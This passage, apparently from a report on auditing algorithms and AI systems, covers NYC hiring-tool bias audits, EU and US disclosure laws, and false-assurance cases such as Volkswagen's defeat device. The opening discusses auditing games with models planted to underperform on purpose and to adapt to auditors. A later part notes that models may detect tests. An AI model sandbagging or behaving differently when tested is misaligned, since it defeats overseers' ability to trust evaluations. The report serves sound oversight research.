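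In other ways, planted behaviours may be harder to find than those that arise on their own. The underperforming models in the UK games had learned directly when to do badly, so they didn't need to reason about it in writing. A model that came to underperform on its own might have to work out when and how to do so, and an auditor could catch it by reading its reasoning. But Taylor and colleagues point out that such a model might also adapt to an auditor's attempts to restore its performance, which theirs couldn't do. There is currently no good way to tell which of these differences matters more. None of the games covers backdoors that cryptography makes undetectable, since a game needs behaviours that a blue team has some chance of finding.

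Auditors' expectations also affect their results. The AuditBench agent knew that every model had a planted behaviour, so it had no reason to stop early. The British blue team expected some of its models to be underperforming, which probably contributed to its false alarms. An auditor who has examined 20 commercial models without finding anything may become less suspicious and less thorough.

A regulator could reduce this problem by mixing planted and clean models, unlabelled, with the real ones that auditors examine. By the rule of three, an auditor would have to examine about 60 clean models without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that her false-alarm rate is below 5%. She would also have to catch the planted behaviour in all of about 60 planted models to show that she misses fewer than 5% of similar behaviours. AuditBench has almost enough planted models for this, but they are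 all variants of one older model, and an auditor would easily tell them apart from a company's latest product. The company would therefore have to plant behaviours in copies of that product itself, or let the regulator do it.

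## What audit and disclosure laws have produced in practice

Legislatures have started to require audits of automated decision systems, mostly without testing how well auditors detect faults. New York City's Local Law 144, which covers software used in hiring and promotion, took effect in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calls the city the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. Researchers have since collected the audits employers published, and state auditors have examined how the city enforces the law.

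### Calculating an impact ratio

In New York City, an employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) sets out what the auditor must calculate. If the tool selects applicants, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, where the selection rate is the share of a group that advances.

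Suppose 230 people apply for a job and 30 of them don't state their sex.

| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Women | 100 | 45 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Unknown | 30 | not counted | – | – |

American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discriminatory impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The women's ratio here is above 0.8. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

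The audit only has to report how many applicants fall in the unknown group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, show how much those applicants could matter. If a group has a known applicants, of whom s advanced, and another x applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between

s/(a + x) and (s + x)/(a + x).

In the example, if all 30 unknown applicants were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 45/130, or 35%, and their ratio would fall to 0.69. If it advanced them all, the women's rate would be higher than the men's.

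Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116. In 83% of them, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for far more applicants than not. Among the audits that gave the number of applicants with missing data, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, where all those applicants belonged to one group. The researchers accept that this is unlikely. When they assumed that those applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure was 28%.

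Chance can also push a ratio below 0.8. If an unbiased tool advances half of all applicants, and there are 100 men and 100 women, one group's ratio will fall below 0.8 about one time in ten. The rule lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This makes statistical sense, since 2% of 1,000 applicants is only 20 people. But Wright and colleagues found that these exclusions removed 20% of the ratios from the audits they read, most of them for Indigenous groups.

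For a tool that gives scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median of the whole sample. Few employers can interview half of their applicants, so this may be the wrong cut-off. If two groups of equal size have scores that follow bell curves of the same width, with averages a quarter of a standard deviation apart, the lower group's rate divided by the higher group's is 0.82 at the median but about 0.6 among the top 5% of applicants. An employer who interviews only that top 5% could therefore publish a ratio above 0.8 while the ratio for its actual selections was far lower.

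### Who supplies the auditor and the data

The employer hires the auditor or relies on an audit that the software's vendor arranged. The city's rule disqualifies auditors who helped build or distribute the tool, work for the employer or vendor, or have a financial interest in either. But it still lets the audited company choose and pay its auditor, the arrangement that produced false reports in Gujarat.

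Cen and Alur point out that the law doesn't settle how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. According to Wright and colleagues, most employers lease their tools, and neither the employers nor their auditors normally have direct access to the vendor's system or its training data. An audit can therefore consist of calculations on records that somebody else selected. Lafargue and colleagues' work on misleading samples, described earlier, shows how much an operator could hide by choosing the records.

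The records should come from real use of the tool, but they may combine several employers' data. Because employers set different cut-offs, a ratio calculated from pooled data may not describe any one employer. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data was included in the audit posted on its website. They also found sets of identical results in different employers' audits, most of them for tools from one vendor, HireVue.

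If there isn't enough real data, the auditor may use test data instead, as 16% of the reports did. One audit took its applicants' scores from a random number generator. With enough made-up applicants, random scores give every group a ratio close to 1, however biased the real tool is. In another audit, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

### Why a missing audit proves little

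Employers must post a summary of the audit on their own websites, and the city keeps no central collection. In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues sent 155 students to search 391 employers' websites for these summaries, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that tell applicants a tool will assess them. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent other kinds of work.

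The figures can't show that most employers were breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. One employer can be covered while another using the same software is not. The employer decides whether its use meets any of these conditions, and an outsider can't see how a hiring manager weighs a score.

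Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit. The rate of compliance with the duty to post could have been anywhere from 5%, if all 267 used covered tools, to 100%, if only those 14 did. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that nobody outside can tell whether a missing audit is a breach. An employer might use no such tool, be unaware of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have put the report somewhere so hard to find that the students missed it. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

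Some employers probably had audits and withheld them. Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason to withhold an audit, because a rejected applicant or a federal agency could use a low published ratio as evidence against them. The fine for not posting is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. One employer removed its report before the study began, but other researchers had saved a copy, which showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

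The published ratios are what one would expect if employers held back bad results. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues read were below 0.8, the threshold for failing the four-fifths rule, but people who worked in the audit industry believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't proof, because the employers that posted results may have had better tools.

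Gerchick and colleagues report at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. This result is closer to the earlier study's than it looks, because an audit counts toward the 53% if it has a single low ratio, and the reports in the earlier study contained about 30 ratios each.

### Enforcement in New York

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by waiting for complaints. In June 2025, its then commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to enforce the law. She also reported few complaints and promised an "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Few complaints are weak evidence of compliance, because an applicant who sees no notice has no way of knowing that a tool rejected her.

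In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% of them never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same 32. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

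This was the kind of re-check that worked in Gujarat, applied here to the regulator, and it was possible only because the audits were public. But if the department mainly reviews posted audits, an employer that posts nothing faces less scrutiny than one that posts a flawed report.

The department agreed to most of the recommendations and promised to route complaints properly, train staff, and interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Since then the city has appointed a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026)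 mentions a joint policy statement on AI enforcement by three city agencies.

These are signs of greater capacity, not results under Local Law 144. In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law. The POWER Act, a bill the mayor announced in October 2026, would let individuals and non-profit groups sue over unlawful business practices. If it covers hiring tools, enforcement would depend less on the department, but applicants would still need to find out that an employer had used one. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a public report on how such tools affect employees.

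### Yearly audits of online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act avoids disputes over who is covered by having the European Commission name the platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. A missing audit would therefore be an obvious breach. Article 37 requires these companies to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, which include assessing and reducing risks to elections, children and fundamental rights.

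The company chooses the auditor. The fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor can't have sold the company related services in the previous year. The auditor may keep the same client for ten years, whereas Gujarat required a change after three. The auditor gets far more access than a New York auditor does, including the right to inspect relevant data and premises and to get answers from staff. The company must publish the report but may remove confidential information. If the auditor's opinion isn't fully positive, the company must explain what it will do about the recommendations.

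Most of the first audit reports came out in November 2024. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so the overall result doesn't distinguish one minor breach from a dozen serious ones. Some auditors understandably declined to reach conclusions on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which leaves readers without an opinion on the matters they are most likely to care about. Other duties are hard to audit. An auditor can check that a company has an advert archive, but there is no agreed measure of whether it has done enough to reduce a risk to elections.

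Article 40 gives outsiders a more direct way to check. Researchers who meet certain conditions can collect a platform's public data, and since October 2025 they have also been able to apply through a national regulator for internal data. The regulator assesses the application, so the platform doesn't choose who studies it.

In December 2025, after its own investigation, the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act. It found that X had obstructed researchers' access to public data, kept an inadequate archive of adverts, and misled users with blue check marks that anyone could buy. Outsiders could document all three breaches, since researchers knew when X had turned them away and anyone could try to use the archive. Documenting that a platform's recommendations harm children is much harder, even with the new access to internal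 data.

### Registers and transparency scores

Some governments publish lists of the algorithms they use. These registers can tell a benefits claimant that a risk score exists, which she needs to know before she can ask about it. But they depend on agencies to report their own AI tools, as a state audit found in New York City (City & State, August 2026). The city responded that its latest yearly list, published in March, contained a record number of tools.

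A record number of tools in a register may mean that agencies are reporting more of their tools, or that they are using more. To measure how complete the register is, an auditor needs a second list that agencies didn't compile for it. She might find 50 tools in a random sample of purchasing records and look for them in the register. If 40 were there, she could estimate that the register covers 80% of purchased tools, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The estimate would leave out free tools and software written by agency staff.

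For AI companies, the best-known measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in the December 2025 edition, but this exaggerates any decline in openness because the researchers had made the indicators more demanding and the list of companies had changed. IBM scored 95 in the 2025 edition, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The index doesn't test whether disclosures are true, or whether the practices they describe are any good, so a company that describes poor safety tests in detail still scores well.

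### Deterrence and paperwork

Supporters of disclosure laws expect companies to behave better when they know that others will read their reports. A little evidence from New York supports this. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in the city because of the law. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because nobody has to publish impact ratios for the people who assess applicants in place of the tools.

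The stronger argument for disclosure is that it creates a record others can use. A journalist or a court can return to a published audit years later, when a new complaint reveals a significance nobody noticed at the time. The Comptroller's review depended on such a record. But New York's record is easily lost, because employers have to keep a summary online for only six months after they last use the tool. Gerchick and colleagues also saw new audits replace old ones at the same web address. They could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports they had found for 2023. They recommend that employers submit every audit to a public collection run by the regulator. An append-only log, like the one for website certificates, would also show whether anyone had changed a report.

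Critics reply that these laws mainly produce documents. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) says that AI audits rarely lead to anyone being held accountable, partly because they examine a model's outputs and not the organisation around it. Much of what Gerchick and colleagues found supports this criticism. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when race or sex was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit where that auditor failed a tool. In 86% of the audits, they couldn't find the date the employer began using the tool, which the law requires.

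Such paperwork can do harm if people take it as proof that a system is unbiased. When the law took effect, some news reports said it made companies prove that their software was free of bias. One vendor claimed that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", which would leave an applicant who read it worse informed than one who had found no audit. As far as the researchers could tell, the public version of that audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group.

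### Duties on developers of frontier AI models

Newer laws apply to companies that develop frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest of these companies to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. When these companies release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million. It does not require an audit, so a company can comply by reporting that no outside evaluators were involved.

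New York State's RAISE Act also relies on published safety plans and requires companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect in January 2027, so it has no results yet.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which require companies to test the most powerful ones for serious risks. The Commission can demand documents. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model, including its source code. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company doesn't choose the examiner, whereas it does under Local Law 144 and the Digital Services Act. But the AI Act doesn't require these evaluations every year, and the power is too new to have a record comparable to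 those of the other two laws.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that publication alone can't justify trust in frontier AI companies, because many relevant details are legitimately secret and the rest often need an expert to interpret them. They propose that independent auditors examine confidential material and publish their conclusions. They also call for a body to supervise these auditors, like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies, and for research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

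Yearly audits suit hiring tools better than frontier models, which developers may change several times a year. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and that the conclusions lapse automatically when those conditions change. A major release or a serious incident would trigger a new review. This would prevent a company from relying on an audit of a model it had replaced, although someone would still have to check that the company reported the replacement.

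California's legislature has considered two ways to organise such a market, neither of which has been tried. AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would create a public list of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. SB 813, in its original form, would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and would give certified developers some protection from lawsuits. That protection would give companies a reason to seek an audit, which Local Law 144 largely fails to do. But companies would also have a reason to choose the most lenient certifier, so the state would have to be willing to withdraw its approval from certifiers that are too lenient.

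## Cases of false assurance and of absence that could not be shown

A test certificate or a clean audit report can be wrong for years before anyone outside finds out. Volkswagen, an American lottery association, the British Post Office and Meta all gave assurances that survived outside checks but that later evidence showed to be false or much weaker than they looked. Iraq had the opposite problem in 2003, when it no longer had the weapons inspectors were looking for but could not convince others they were gone.

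### Volkswagen's emissions test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States as meeting the country's strict limits on nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and lung disease. Laboratories checked such claims by running a car on rollers through a published sequence of speeds and analysing its exhaust. A fixed sequence makes results comparable but also makes the test easy to recognise. Volkswagen's engine software tracked the steering wheel's position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the pollution controls at full strength when these readings matched a test and turned them down in ordinary driving.

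More laboratory tests would not have helped. A thousand clean runs would have shown only that the cars were clean on the rollers.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, knew that diesel cars in Europe polluted more on the road than in tests, and it expected cars built for the American limits to do better. It paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure three of them with portable instruments. The engineers drove one, a Volkswagen Passat, from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. In 2014 they reported that the Passat had emitted 5 to 20 times the legal limit on the road and a Volkswagen Jetta 15 to 35 times, although both cars had passed the laboratory test on rollers. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

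The road measurements showed that something was wrong, but not why. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars, found that they still polluted too much, and joined the federal Environmental Protection Agency in threatening to withhold approval for the 2016 models. Volkswagen then admitted in September 2015 that it had designed the cars' original software to cheat. About 11 million cars worldwide had that software.

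### The Hot Lotto number generator

Several American states ran the Hot Lotto game through the Multi-State Lottery Association. A computer in a locked room drew the winning numbers under camera surveillance, and an outside firm had checked the software. But Eddie Tipton, the association's security director, had planted code in the computers he supplied to several states. According to The Gazette, it let him predict the winning numbers on certain dates. The code was in effect a backdoor triggered by the date. On other days the draws were random, so a statistical test would not have detected the code unless the computer's clock showed one of those dates.

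Tipton bought the winning ticket for a $16.5 million jackpot in December 2010. GGB News' *Supreme court overturns rigging conviction* describes how lawyers for a trust in Belize presented the ticket a year later, hours before the deadline, and would not say who had bought it. The Iowa Lottery refused to pay and asked for a criminal investigation. The investigation made no progress until 2014, when investigators released a petrol station's video of the buyer, a man in a hooded jacket who turned out to be Tipton.

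*How lottery insider allegedly fixed jackpots* (2015) reports that prosecutors at Tipton's 2015 trial alleged he had set the cameras in the secure room to record only one second per minute, then installed a program from a USB drive. They could not produce the program. Courthouse News quotes an appeal court as saying that the jury could reasonably infer the tampering from circumstantial evidence. Investigators later found code on an old draw computer in Wisconsin, and when they recreated a 2007 draw, the computer produced the same winning numbers. Prosecutors said that Tipton had added the code after the outside firm's audit.

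Iowa's Supreme Court overturned Eddie Tipton's conviction over the 2010 jackpot because the investigation had taken too long. By then he had agreed to plead guilty to rigging other jackpots, according to the Associated Press' *Court says Iowa lottery rigging investigation took too long* (2017).

If the Wisconsin account is right, the audit may have been accurate when it was done, and comparing the running program with a reproducible build of the audited code could have exposed the change. If several outside parties had contributed to the seed, as in the proposed design for the visa lottery, Tipton would also have found the draw much harder to predict, and anyone could have rerun it. He was caught because the lottery would not pay an anonymous winner and a shop had kept its video, not because of the audit or the locked room.

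### The Post Office's Horizon system

Horizon is an accounting system that Fujitsu built for the British Post Office. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, were liable for shortfalls in their accounts. After Horizon arrived, many reported shortfalls they could not explain. The Post Office insisted that the system was reliable and that nobody could alter a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. It also brought many of the prosecutions of subpostmasters over these shortfalls.

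The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) cites reports of more than 900 convictions based on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 convictions in the previous 11 years. The yearly rate rose sixfold or sevenfold. Such a large rise should have made the Post Office suspect the software, even though the new system may have exposed thefts that older accounts missed.

A subpostmaster could not easily test that suspicion. She could see the totals on her own terminal, but Fujitsu kept the detailed logs and the records of known errors. In 2007 Lee Castleton, who represented himself in court, failed to persuade a judge that Horizon had caused a shortfall of about £26,000 at his branch. The judge ordered him to pay the shortfall and £321,000 in legal costs.

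The Post Office eventually hired outside examiners, the forensic accountants Second Sight, in 2012. The firm reported the next year that the Post Office had told it about two defects affecting 76 branches. The Post Office dismissed Second Sight in 2015 and ended its mediation scheme at about the same time, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*.

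Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. In 2015 a former Fujitsu engineer, Richard Roll, told the BBC that staff could change branch accounts remotely. About 550 subpostmasters then sued, which forced the Post Office and Fujitsu to hand over records of known errors. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs had caused shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could add, change or delete transactions without the subpostmaster knowing. The Post Office spent more than £100 million fighting the claims. Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024.

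### Should courts presume that computers work?

Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone who relied on a computer record in an English court had to show that the computer had been working properly. This rule was not very demanding, and in one case the courts accepted a store detective's word that the tills were working. Parliament repealed it in 1999. Since then, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

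Critics object that the presumption effectively reverses the burden of proof, since a defendant has to find faults in a system she cannot inspect. In 2024 Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters for more than a decade, proposed replacing it. He suggested that a court might consider, among other things, how the operator fixed errors and prevented unauthorised access, and how often an independent body had audited the system.

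In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed a simpler version in the House of Lords, as an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill. It would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. The justice minister, Baroness Levitt, replied that an estimated 90% of criminal cases involve some computer evidence, most of it uncontroversial, such as security video or hospital notes (Parallel Parliament, *All 10 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 10th Mar 2026*, 2026). As a former defence lawyer, she expected the defence to demand proof of reliability whenever that might help a client. In many rape and domestic abuse cases the evidence includes social media messages, and British police cannot compel a foreign platform to confirm that its computers were working.

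Earlier in the debate, Arbuthnot cited a letter from the minister that described stricter rules in France, Germany and India. He said the criminal courts there had not ground to a halt. This weakens the minister's prediction, though other countries' courts may handle challenges to evidence differently.

Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment at the end of the debate and said that much would depend on the detail of new court rules and guidance for prosecutors (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The bill became law on 8 May 2026 (UK Parliament, 2026), without her clause. In September 2026 the ministry's page still labelled its consultation a "Closed call for evidence", which suggests that the ministry had not yet published a response. The presumption therefore appears to remain in force.

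The legal presumption that computers are reliable may have done less damage than its critics think. According to Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, nobody seems to have quoted the presumption in any case involving a subpostmaster. Levitt also reported that some respondents to the consultation blamed the convictions mainly on prosecutors who had withheld evidence. Courts can trust a computer without citing a rule, and a different rule would not have given Castleton the error records. In the same debate, Baroness Kidron asked how people could contest a computer's evidence without proper access to the system.

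The same kind of dispute continues over Capture, an accounting program that some branches used before Horizon. Lord Beamish told the Lords that the Post Office was opposing the first Capture case to reach the Court of Appeal. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* mentions another case, the cover-up of a software bug in the courts service that caused evidence to be lost or overwritten, or to appear lost.

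### Meta's Ad Library

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has run a searchable public library of adverts since 2018. In 2024 Japanese regulators were searching it for scams, and Meta realised that they treated these searches as a simple test of how well it was tackling fraud. Reuters (2025) reported, from internal documents, that Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to find scam adverts, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the adverts that looked fraudulent.

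One memo recorded fewer than 100 such adverts in a week and none in the last four days. A prominent legislator said publicly that fraudulent adverts were decreasing, and Japan did not introduce the compulsory identity checks on advertisers that Meta had feared. Meta then used the method in other countries, with keyword lists for each. Staff wrote that they wanted to make problem adverts "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists".

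Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that this was not misleading because the company deleted the adverts from its platforms as well as from the library. He said that fewer scams in the library meant fewer on the platforms, and that users' reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year. In response to an earlier Reuters report by Horwitz and Tham, he had said that the internal documents gave "a selective view".

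Stone is right that users were better off without the deleted adverts. But suppose a country has 10,000 scam adverts and the regulator's usual searches find 500 of them. If Meta deletes those 500, the searches will find nothing, even though the other 9,500 scam adverts remain. The fall in users' reports would be better evidence, because users come across scams without searching for the regulator's keywords, but that figure comes from Meta.

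Godinot and colleagues treat the case as an example of how a company can manipulate an audit when it can see the auditor's queries. In their calculations, the operator falsifies a few answers, which Meta did not need to do because it could remove the adverts before the regulator searched for them. A regulator could avoid this by collecting adverts from volunteers' accounts, as long as the company did not know whose accounts they were.

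A regulator can measure a real fall in scam adverts in its own country without seeing that some of them have moved elsewhere. Meta's own tests found that compulsory identity checks reduced scam adverts by up to 29% in the places that required them. But when Taiwan's rules blocked an advert, Meta's system showed it more often to users in other countries.

### Iraq's missing weapons

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and to give up the weapons under international supervision. Iraq secretly destroyed many of them that summer with no inspectors present, and kept few records. It also hid the extent of its biological programme until 1995, when the defection of Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the weapons programmes, prompted it to hand over a large store of documents.

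When inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, they could not confirm that it had destroyed all the anthrax, VX nerve agent and other weapons material it had once made or imported. Hans Blix, who led the chemical and biological inspections, told the Security Council in February 2003, "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist." He added that he could not exclude the possibility.

United Nations inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections in Iraq and found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), reported on 7 March 2003 that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded two weeks later. The American-led team that searched the country afterwards found some old chemical munitions but no stockpiles, and concluded that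 Iraq had destroyed most of its stocks in 1991.

The value of the clean inspections, like that of an audit that finds nothing, depended on how likely the inspectors were to find hidden weapons. Suppose someone was 90% sure beforehand that Iraq had stockpiles and thought inspectors had a 50% chance of finding them. After a search that found nothing, that person should still have been 82% sure. Someone with the same starting belief who thought the inspectors had a 95% chance of finding any stockpiles should have been only 31% sure. The two could have accepted Blix's report in full and still disagreed about whether Iraq was armed.

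Better records would have helped both, but Iraq could not create records of the destruction twelve years after it happened. It offered to have soil from the dump sites tested, though such tests could hardly establish how much VX or anthrax it had poured away. Its earlier lies also made its true statements less convincing.

### South Africa's dismantled bombs

South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and dismantled them before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme in March 1993 and invited the IAEA to examine it. Inspectors visited the sites, questioned people who had worked on the weapons, and studied years of operating records from the enrichment plant. From these they estimated how much weapons-grade uranium the plant could have produced and compared this with the amount South Africa had declared. The figures were consistent,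 and the agency accepted that the programme had ended.

South Africa's records were incomplete because it had destroyed its weapon designs and many policy documents. But the uranium from its dismantled bombs remained, so inspectors could measure it. Iraq's chemical and biological agents had gone into the ground or decayed. South Africa had also ended its programme by choice, while Iraq had spent years obstructing inspectors. With only two countries to compare, nobody can tell how much of the difference in outcome came from openness and how much from the material.

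The IAEA concludes that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" only for countries that have accepted an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. It bases this conclusion, its broadest, on finding "no indication" that anyone had diverted declared nuclear material from peaceful use and "no indication" of undeclared material or activities.

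If a country has only the standard agreement, or the agency has not finished its evaluation, the agency leaves out the word "all" and concludes only that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. The distinction matters because, before 1991, the agency regularly checked Iraq's declared material and found it in order while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings near the ones inspectors visited.

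A software auditor could follow the agency's practice. She would state which versions, records and kinds of behaviour she examined, and limit her conclusion to those unless she had enough access to look for what the operator had not declared.

### How the truth came out

| Case | What outsiders relied on | What revealed the truth | Who had to prove their case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Laboratory tests | Road measurements, then pressure from regulators | Volkswagen, to get its cars approved |
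| Hot Lotto | Audited software and a secure room | A suspicious claim and a shop's video | The claimant, then prosecutors |
| Horizon | The Post Office's assurances | The press, a former Fujitsu engineer and a lawsuit | In practice, subpostmasters |
| Meta | Searches of the Ad Library | Internal documents and the press | Regulators who wanted stricter rules |
| Iraq | Declarations and inspections | A search after the invasion | Iraq |

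These cases show how checks fail but not how often, because undiscovered deceptions go unreported. They also over-represent deceptions that left evidence outside the operator's control. GGB News reports that Tipton and his associates bought and claimed winning tickets from 2005 to 2011. The authorities linked him to the other jackpots only after they investigated the one ticket he bought in front of a camera. If he had sent someone else to buy that ticket, Hot Lotto might still appear well run. Unjustified suspicions are also hard to count, because few accused parties undergo a search as thorough as the one in Iraq.

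Of these deceptions, only Volkswagen's came to light through a technical measurement the operator did not control. That measurement was possible because anyone can buy a car and drive it with instruments on board. Nobody could take away a copy of Horizon and test it, so the subpostmasters needed a former engineer to say what to look for and a court to order disclosure, while the press kept their complaints alive. In Meta's case, the regulators' searches looked reassuring until Reuters obtained documents explaining why. An operator can also voluntarily open its records to outsiders, as an AI company did after a 2026 incident described in the next section.

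Who bore the burden of proof affected what happened once doubts arose. Regulators could refuse to approve Volkswagen's new cars until the company explained the road measurements, so they did not have to find the cheating code in its software. The Iowa Lottery could similarly withhold the prize without proving fraud. Subpostmasters had no such power. They had to pay any shortfall they could not explain, and some went to prison.

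Putting the burden on the operator works only if the operator can still produce the evidence, and Iraq could not. Before a benefits agency's software makes any decisions, a legislature could tell the agency that it will have to prove any score a claimant gives a specific reason to doubt. The agency would then know to keep a log and publish commitments from the first day, and a court could count a missing record against it. This would avoid Levitt's problem of having to prove that every computer works in every case. But a claimant who has never seen the program may have little to offer beyond a score that doesn't fit her circumstances, so the court would have to accept that as enough to make the agency produce its records.

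## Outside assessors inside AI companies

AI companies hold most of the evidence about their own models, so some assessors have started working from inside the companies' offices. Brundage and colleagues set out a framework for this in January 2026. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor needs deep, secure access to information that isn't public, which may include the model's internals, training processes, records of how the company makes decisions, and interviews with staff.

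Audits can be graded by AI Assurance Level (AAL), from AAL-1 to AAL-4. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. AAL-1 matches the best practice of early 2026. An AAL-2 audit uses more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the company as a whole, so an outsider can also learn something about how it manages risk. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors take still less on trust, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any significant deception by the company.

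Brundage and colleagues say that neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Readers of an AAL-2 report therefore still have to assume that the company didn't seriously deceive its auditor.

A company may use a model internally for months before anyone outside can test it, which is one reason to look beyond a single model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model shortly before release comes too late to catch harm during that period. These tests also reveal little about the company's safeguards, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff run the model. The model may also detect that it is being tested.

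Companies can give outside assessors some protection without bringing them into the company. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot at Google in which the company could not see the evaluator's test prompts. This stops staff from preparing the model for a particular test, but the model still has to process the prompts and could detect their purpose.

### Risk reports and safety cases

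Many outside reviews start from a document the company has written, such as a risk report or a safety case, which gives the reviewer definite claims to check. A risk report describes what could go wrong with a company's models and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. A safety case is an argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed a pilot risk report that Anthropic produced in 2025. Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. The documents are probably the best evidence, because staff wrote them before knowing what the reviewers would ask.

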